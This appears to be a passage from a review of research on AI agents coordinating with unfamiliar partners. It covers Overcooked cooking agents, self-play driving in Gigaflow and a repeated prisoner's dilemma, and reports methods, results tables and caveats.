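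*Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (2025) reports more success. Its method creates partners during training and can choose partner and kitchen together, favouring combinations at the limit of what the agent can currently manage. The method outperformed the comparison methods on the benchmark of Ruhdorfer and colleagues and with people. Zhang and colleagues were therefore not the first to combine the two kinds of variety successfully, although they describe their work that way.

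Their method has two stages. In the first, several agents train separately by self-play across generated kitchens, as in CEC. The researchers freeze six of them, each at an early, a middle and a late point in training. In the second stage, a new agent trains with these frozen partners, again in generated kitchens, to maximise the average of S(a, p, m) over partners and kitchens.

The new agent also has to predict the next state of the game. A network with memory compresses everything the agent has seen so far into a list of numbers, z. One part of the network uses z to choose an action. Another uses z and the chosen action to predict the next state, and pays a penalty of

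−log(probability it gave to the true next state)

The penalty is 0.69 if the agent assigned the true state a probability of 50 per cent, and 0.11 if it assigned 90 per cent. The agent knows its own action but not its partner's, so it can predict well only if z contains information about what the partner is likely to do. For example, if the partner is holding an onion next to a pot, the agent should expect one more onion in the pot. Training maximises the game score minus a multiple of this penalty.

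Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in a foraging game, in which two agents score only while both stand on the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play or FCP with the goals in fixed places failed when the goals moved. CEC agents coped with new places, but when the partner was new as well, they scored only about half as much as agents trained by the combined method. In the grid game of Jha and colleagues, by contrast, CEC agents scored 0.93 with strangers, close to the 0.955 that perfect play would have earned. How much varying the environment helps agents play with strangers can therefore differ widely, even between simple games.

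In Overcooked, the combined method had the highest average cross-play score in both the five original kitchens and 100 new ones, and it also did best with human proxies. Seventy-three people played in either Counter Circuit or the Coordination Ring, with one agent from each of six methods. They scored significantly more points with the combined method's agent than with any other, including those from CEC, FCP, MEP and CoMeDi. They also found it more adaptive and less frustrating. The six methods did not include E3T, which had done better than CEC when paired with people in the earlier study.

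Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play scores throughout training. Zhang and colleagues did not test that version with people, so it is unclear how much of the human result depended on prediction. The lead over CEC is also hard to attribute to partners alone, because the CEC agent had neither the combined agent's new partners nor its prediction task. The combined method also used about seven times as much training, since each of the six partners and the final agent trained for 3 billion steps.

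There is better evidence that the combined agent adapts. The researchers could tell from z whether its partner came from an early, middle or late point in training, with accuracy improving as the game went on. They could not do this with a CEC agent. In one situation in the Coordination Ring, the agent held an onion while one pot needed one more and a closer pot needed two. It tended to use the closer pot with a skilled partner, apparently relying on the partner to add the last onion, but with a weak partner it went to the pot it could fill by itself.

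By one measure, the best agent came from the least varied population of partners. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the members of each population differed in their choice of actions in the original kitchens, with 0 meaning that they all behaved alike. Their own population scored 0.30, compared with 0.31 for FCP, 0.34 for MEP and 0.43 for CoMeDi. This measure ignores how the partners behave in other kitchens.

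### Blocking part of the kitchen

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, change the environment for the partner only. The partner receives

R − α / (d + ε)

where R is the normal reward, d is the distance between the current state and a "blocked" state, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. In the corridor, blocking the right-hand side would produce a partner that keeps left. The partner knows which state is blocked, but the agent doesn't. The agent earns the normal reward and plays half its games with such partners and half with a copy of itself.

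Blocking the only onion pile would produce a useless partner. The method therefore estimates the loss in score from each block, and by the end of training chooses a state with probability proportional to e^(−loss). A block that reduces the score by three points more than another is then about 20 times less likely to be chosen.

Kang and colleagues first tested the methods on a game in which four agents must each stand on a different goal, with 24 ways to assign the goals. Every method scored more than 940 when agents played with copies of themselves. With unfamiliar partners, state blocking scored 957, FCP 236, and the others less than 150. The table gives the methods' cross-play scores in Overcooked.

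| Kitchen | Self-play | FCP | CEC | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 499 | 479 | 251 | 493 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |

In tests with 40 people, state blocking also scored highest in all five kitchens. However, the researchers tuned its settings separately for each kitchen, which may have increased its lead.

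CEC did worse than FCP in four of the five kitchens, which contradicts the result of Jha and colleagues. However, a single CEC agent played in all the kitchens, while the other methods trained a specialist for each. Baseline scores also vary greatly between studies. In Forced Coordination, self-play agents scored about 200 with copies of themselves both in this experiment and in that of Gessler and colleagues, but with unfamiliar partners they scored 10 in this one and 138 in Gessler's. It is therefore unsettled whether training in varied kitchens works better than training with varied partners when the kitchen is familiar.

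The agent always trains in the same kitchen, and the blocked states, which Kang and colleagues describe as virtual environments, serve to vary how its partners behave. Without the blocked partners, the score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38. E3T also scored 38 there, which is expected because the rest of the method is much the same as E3T. Training took about two and a half hours per kitchen, compared with 44 hours for CEC, but only CEC produces an agent meant for kitchens it has never seen.

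### Conventions that survive a change of kitchen

Varying the environment removes a convention only if the convention depends on something that varies. If the walker from the corridor game trains by self-play in a thousand corridors of different lengths and widths, it can keep right in all of them and will still collide with a stranger who keeps left. In a kitchen, an agent can't always use the pot by the door if the pot keeps moving, but it can walk clockwise around any ring, even one turned by 90 degrees. Zhang and colleagues found that among partners that had all trained across generated kitchens, some preferred to set off clockwise in one corner of the Coordination Ring and others anticlockwise.

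Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which conventions matter more. The cooks see only nearby squares, the recipe changes, and only one cook can see which soup to make. The cooks can lose points for a wrong soup. Self-play agents invented signals that meant nothing to agents from other runs, such as putting a particular ingredient on the middle counter. The table gives average scores in the simplest kitchen of each type.

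| How the second cook can learn the recipe | Self-play, with a copy | Self-play, with strangers | Varied starts, with strangers | FCP, with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first cook pays to press a button that displays it | 154 | −55 | −17 | 46 |
| Both cooks see whether a delivery was correct | 145 | −81 | −55 | 6 |
| The first cook starts cooking it | 172 | 36 | 112 | 1 |

Varied starting states helped most in the third kitchen, where an ingredient in the pot shows what the soup should contain, much as Kim's drawings resembled what they stood for. Varied starts helped less in the other two kitchens, where agents can use arbitrary signals. FCP did best with strangers there, but its scores were still low. The population was small, and the FCP agents scored only 22 to 64 even with copies of themselves, so a better-trained population might do better. In the second kitchen, though,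 no fixed code works with every stranger, so the agents have to work one out during the game.

These experiments suggest another explanation for FCP's success in the standard kitchens. The half-trained and untrained partners may have helped it so much by leaving the kitchen in states that a self-play agent would never reach. If so, varied starting states might provide much of the same benefit without a population. Gessler and colleagues did not compare the two methods in the standard kitchens or test either with people.

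## Driving and repeated dilemmas: partners of randomly assigned types

In most of the cooking studies, the differences between partners came from training runs. Researchers have come closer to domain randomisation by giving every driver in simulated traffic random preferences and by giving opponents in a repeated game random rules of play.

### One network for every driver

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a single network to drive every vehicle in a simulator called Gigaflow. The simulator runs 38,400 worlds in parallel, each with up to 150 road users. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The researchers estimate that training costs under $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 for the full run.

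All the road users are copies of the same network, so this is self-play, but each copy gets its own random type. The type includes the vehicle's size, from about the footprint of a pedestrian to 7 metres long, its top speed, and how strongly it responds to the controls. It also includes the weights in the driver's reward. A driver earns 1 point for reaching a waypoint, and for a collision at v metres per second it loses

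α + 0.1v

points, where α is a random number between 0 and 3. At 10 metres per second, a crash costs the most reckless driver as much as one waypoint and the most cautious driver as much as four. Other random weights apply to leaving the road, running red lights, braking harshly and reversing. Some drivers prefer to keep up to half a metre to one side of the lane's centre, and a few are willing to drive against the traffic.

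A driver knows its own type but not anyone else's. It observes the position, direction, speed and size of the 20 nearest road users within 200 metres, but not their destinations or reward weights. By design, up to 5 per cent of drivers are occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random moments.

The network has no memory, so it can respond only to what other cars are doing now. In tests, it changed lanes when a scripted car cut in, and it overtook a scripted car that stopped unexpectedly. A car on the wrong side of the road also reveals something about its driver. But the network can't take into account that a car ran a red light a minute ago, so it needs a policy that is reasonably safe with every type of driver.

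An invented example shows how random types encourage such a policy. Suppose two cars reach a junction together. Driving on is worth 1 point if the other car gives way and leads to a crash if it doesn't, while waiting is worth 0.8. The most cautious driver should drive on only if more than 96 per cent of other drivers would give way, and the most reckless only if more than 90 per cent would. If 5 per cent of drivers never give way, the cautious driver does best to wait for everybody, like the walker that waits in the corridor.

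### Results on unfamiliar benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the trained network on three driving benchmarks without further training. It beat the best earlier system on each, although those systems were specialists.

| Benchmark | Who controls the other cars | Gigaflow | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | Hand-written rules | 94.7 | 88.3 |
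| nuPlan | A car-following formula | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | A car-following formula | 99.2 | 94.3 |

The Waymax score is the researchers' own combination of progress, collisions and leaving the road. In nuPlan, the network had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and the researchers blamed all of them on sensor errors, faulty starting positions or other road users.

These drivers were new to the network, but they were simulated. The nuPlan and Waymax scenarios start from recorded human traffic, and a formula then controls the other cars' speed. They probably behave more predictably than the drivers the network met in training. CARLA's roads were also largely familiar, because Gigaflow trained on stretched and mirrored versions of CARLA's maps.

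In a separate test, the network drove over 3 million km on average between incidents. The paper compares this with 829,000 km per police-reported crash for human drivers in the United States. But the same network drove every car in that test, with reward weights chosen for safety, so the result is a self-play score and is weak evidence of how often the network would crash among unfamiliar drivers.

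### How much did the random types contribute?

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues argue that the random reward weights made the network more robust, because it had to handle drivers with hidden goals and habits. They ran an ablation without the random weights, using about 30 per cent of the full computing budget, but reported the outcome only in a bar chart of combined error rates. The ablation also doesn't isolate the effect of varied partners, because fixing the weights makes the other drivers more alike and also limits the learning driver to practising one style. A cleaner experiment would fix the learning driver's weights and vary only those of the other drivers.

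Variety in the roads may explain part of the result. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained drivers by self-play on different numbers of maps and tested them among cars controlled by a car-following formula.

| Maps in training | Score | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 42.8% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 28.9% |
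| 1,000 | 0.84 | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | 0.89 | 3.8% |

Training on more maps turned a very poor driving agent into a fairly good one, just as training in more kitchens helped the cooking agents. Gigaflow used only eight basic maps, but they contained 136 km of road in total, and the researchers distorted them into 128 variants. They also randomised the traffic lights, which they credit with preventing the network from overfitting to so few maps.

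Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar method with random reward weights on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use it in a real car. Their two networks scored between 17 and 30 on the CARLA routes, where Gigaflow had scored 92 to 99. The networks were about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and were trained on far less driving and none of CARLA's maps, so the comparison doesn't show that random types are useless.

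The low scores also had little to do with hitting other cars. The better of the two networks at avoiding collisions, a transformer, collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's network did. It lost points mainly for ignoring stop signs, taking wrong turns and crossing red lights. (In about 16 per cent of the red-light violations that the researchers inspected, it had driven around the stop line through the oncoming lane, which training didn't penalise.)

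Sisask and colleagues checked whether random weights produced drivers that behaved differently. Drivers that put little weight on avoiding collisions (below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1) crashed more. They were involved in 49 per cent of collisions between vehicles, although only 19 per cent of random pairs would include one. The other driver's weight made little difference, which suggests that a careful driver can only partly make up for a careless one.

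Varying the penalty for leaving the road produced less variety in behaviour. Drivers with a weight below 0.25 left the road more often, but all those above it behaved about the same, so three quarters of the range added almost no variety in this respect. Even an engineer who sets the distribution of reward weights exactly may not know how varied the resulting behaviour will be.

Randomising the physics had a clearer effect. The researchers varied each car's steering and acceleration by up to 10 per cent, without including the changes in the network's input. Without this variation in training, the network made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars handle differently. The researchers did not report a version without random reward weights.

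### Who gives way

Random preferences don't necessarily prevent private conventions. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one coming from a side road with a stop line. Their network drove both cars and never crashed, but the car on the main road gave way 59 per cent of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed who gave way in only one encounter.

The two cars had a reliable way to decide who went first, but it was different from the one people use. All the types of driver in training shared one network, so reckless and cautious drivers could still rely on the same habits at a junction. The test used only cautious drivers, so it doesn't show how far these habits depend on type.

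Rule-based cars in CARLA didn't share these habits. The network sometimes pulled out to overtake when another car was coming the other way, and both cars braked and never moved again. Sisask and colleagues attribute their poor results partly to the network relying too much on other drivers' cooperation. *SPACeR* (2025) similarly warns that self-play driving policies in general may not coordinate safely with people.

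One remedy is to add human data. *SPACeR* uses a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour during self-play. Cornelisse and colleagues used recorded human driving directly. With 100 maps, half an hour of recordings reduced at-fault collisions from 28.9 to 16.8 per cent. Three hours helped less, reducing them to 21.8 per cent.

### Identifying an opponent in a repeated dilemma

A driver may pass another car only once, but players in a repeated game have time to learn about each other. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues used a 100-round prisoner's dilemma in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. In each round, two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1.

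A learning agent plays half its games with another learning agent and half with a simple partner. The simple partner is defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers draw each probability uniformly between 0 and 1. The learning agent has a memory but is not told which partner it is facing.

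To see why identifying the partner is useful, consider partners that respond only to the agent's last move. Such a partner cooperates with probability p after the agent has cooperated and q after it has defected. After the first round, always cooperating earns 2p − 1 per round on average, and always defecting earns 2q. Cooperation therefore pays more only if

p − q > ½

which is true of one in eight partners if p and q are random. An agent that can't tell these partners apart does best to defect, while one that can will cooperate with the few that reward it. In the dilemma of Madhushani and colleagues, no training partner rewarded cooperation, so the agent had no reason to look for one.

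The researchers tried two learning methods. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. In the other, a network learns to predict the whole game, including its own moves, its partner's moves and the rewards. Before each move, it simulates the next 15 rounds and chooses action a with a probability proportional to

p(a | x) × e^(0.01 Q)

where x is the history of the game, p(a | x) is the network's prediction of its own move, and Q is the average simulated score after that move. If one move leads to 10 more points than the other, its weight rises by only about 10 per cent relative to the other's. But the network then learns from these slightly better games, and the researchers repeat the process 30 times.

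### From identification to cooperation

Learning agents in the mixed pool came to cooperate with each other under both methods, which is surprising because most of the simple partners reward defection. Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation by training the agents in separate steps.

They trained an agent only against simple partners. It learned to identify its partner during a game and switch to the best response. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means rewarding the partner's cooperation just enough to keep it cooperating while taking a larger share.

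For example, suppose the extorter cooperates 80 per cent of the time after its partner has cooperated, and never after its partner has defected. A partner that always cooperates then earns 0.6 points per round and one that always defects earns nothing, so an adaptive partner learns to cooperate. The extorter then earns 1.2 points per round, more than the 1 point it would earn if both always cooperated. An agent that always defected could not be extorted in this way, because it would not respond to the reward.

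In the last step, the researchers trained two extorters against each other. Each rewarded the other for cooperating, and both became more cooperative, within games and over training. With ordinary reinforcement learning, however, some pairs later went back to defecting. The mixed pool combines these steps because each agent has to adapt to the simple partners and can also exploit other learners' adaptation.

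Two ablations support this explanation. Agents that trained only with another learning agent ended up defecting. Agents that trained with the full mixed pool also ended up defecting if they were given the simple partner's five probabilities, or a signal that the partner was another learner. The agents learned to cooperate only when they trained with varied partners and had to work out each partner's type from its behaviour.

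In the first ablation, the researchers also changed the prediction method's initial practice data from games between simple partners to random moves. This makes that method's result slightly harder to attribute to the ablation alone, but ordinary reinforcement learning, which used no such data, gave the same result.

The experiment is stronger evidence about how cooperation can arise than about how agents treat strangers, because the cooperating learners had trained together. The tests with particular fixed strategies used partners that the agent may never have met, but these came from the same five-probability family as the training partners. The agents also mostly defected against simple partners that did not reciprocate.

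Weis and colleagues expect their findings to be useful for large language models, which already adapt to the contents of a conversation and learn from very diverse data. Their agents were small recurrent networks that played only this game, so the experiment doesn't test that expectation.

### Choosing a specialist for the partner

Weis and colleagues left the network to learn how to identify its partner. Ni and colleagues instead built partner identification into the system of specialists they had tried in the signalling game. In one Overcooked kitchen, the system sorted ten training partners into three groups and trained a specialist for each group.

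To choose a specialist during a game, the system predicts the partner's next task, such as picking up an onion. One network is trained for partners in general and bases its prediction on the current partner's behaviour so far. Each group also has its own network, which predicts the next task as if the partner belonged to that group. The system adds up the differences between the general prediction and each group's prediction over time, and uses the specialist for the group with the smallest total.

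Suppose the general network gives an 80 per cent chance that the partner will fetch an onion, while one group's network gives 75 per cent and another's gives 10. The differences are 0.007 and 1.15 by the measure Ni and colleagues use, so the first group is a much better match. At the start of a game, the system has no evidence about the partner, so it picks a specialist at random.

They tested the system in seven kitchens with ten held-out partners and compared it with a single best response to the whole pool. The specialists did at least as well in six kitchens when the agent could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when it could see only part of it. Removing either the grouping or the selection lowered the average score.

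In the hardest kitchen, the single best response also improved as the training pool grew from 5 to 75 partners, though less than the specialists did. A more varied pool can therefore help a single policy, even if the policy doesn't make full use of the variety. However, the test partners were new but of a familiar kind, since they learned from randomly modified rewards, as the training partners did.

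Inference is harder when the partner is out of sight. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, train an agent to estimate where its partner is and what it is likely to do, immediately and in the longer run. The agent gets the true answers only as feedback in training and relies on its own observations afterwards. With 12 held-out partners, it scored 249 in an open layout and 126 in a ring. GOAT, the best of the other methods in both layouts, scored 166 and 77. In a third layout, the agent's lead was well within the margin of error. Yang and colleagues also improved how they generate training partners, so inference accounts for only part of these gains.

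### When it pays to find out

| Case | Source of the partner's type | Memory | How the agent copes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | Random reward weights and vehicle | No | One policy for all types |
| Repeated dilemma | Random rule for responding to the last round | Yes | Identifies the partner and adapts |
| Ni and colleagues | Random changes to rewards, then grouping | Yes | Identifies the group and picks a specialist |

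A robust policy suits driving because encounters are short and a wrong guess can end in a crash. A player in the repeated dilemma loses at most a few points by testing its partner in the first rounds, and then has most of the game left to use what it learns. In the cooking game, starting with the wrong specialist wastes time but rarely ruins the game.

Knowing a partner's type also has different effects in cooperative and mixed-motive games. Cooks who share a reward can only benefit from knowing how their partner works, as long as they use the information well. In the repeated dilemma, however, agents that knew their partner's type from the start did worse, because they never became responsive enough for other learners to steer them towards cooperation.

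Drivers might still benefit from some memory, for instance to keep their distance from a car that has been swerving. Sisask and colleagues trained one network with memory and one without, and the one with memory hit other vehicles more often in CARLA. But the networks differed in design and in how much driving practice they had, so a fair test would compare the same network with and without memory in the same traffic.
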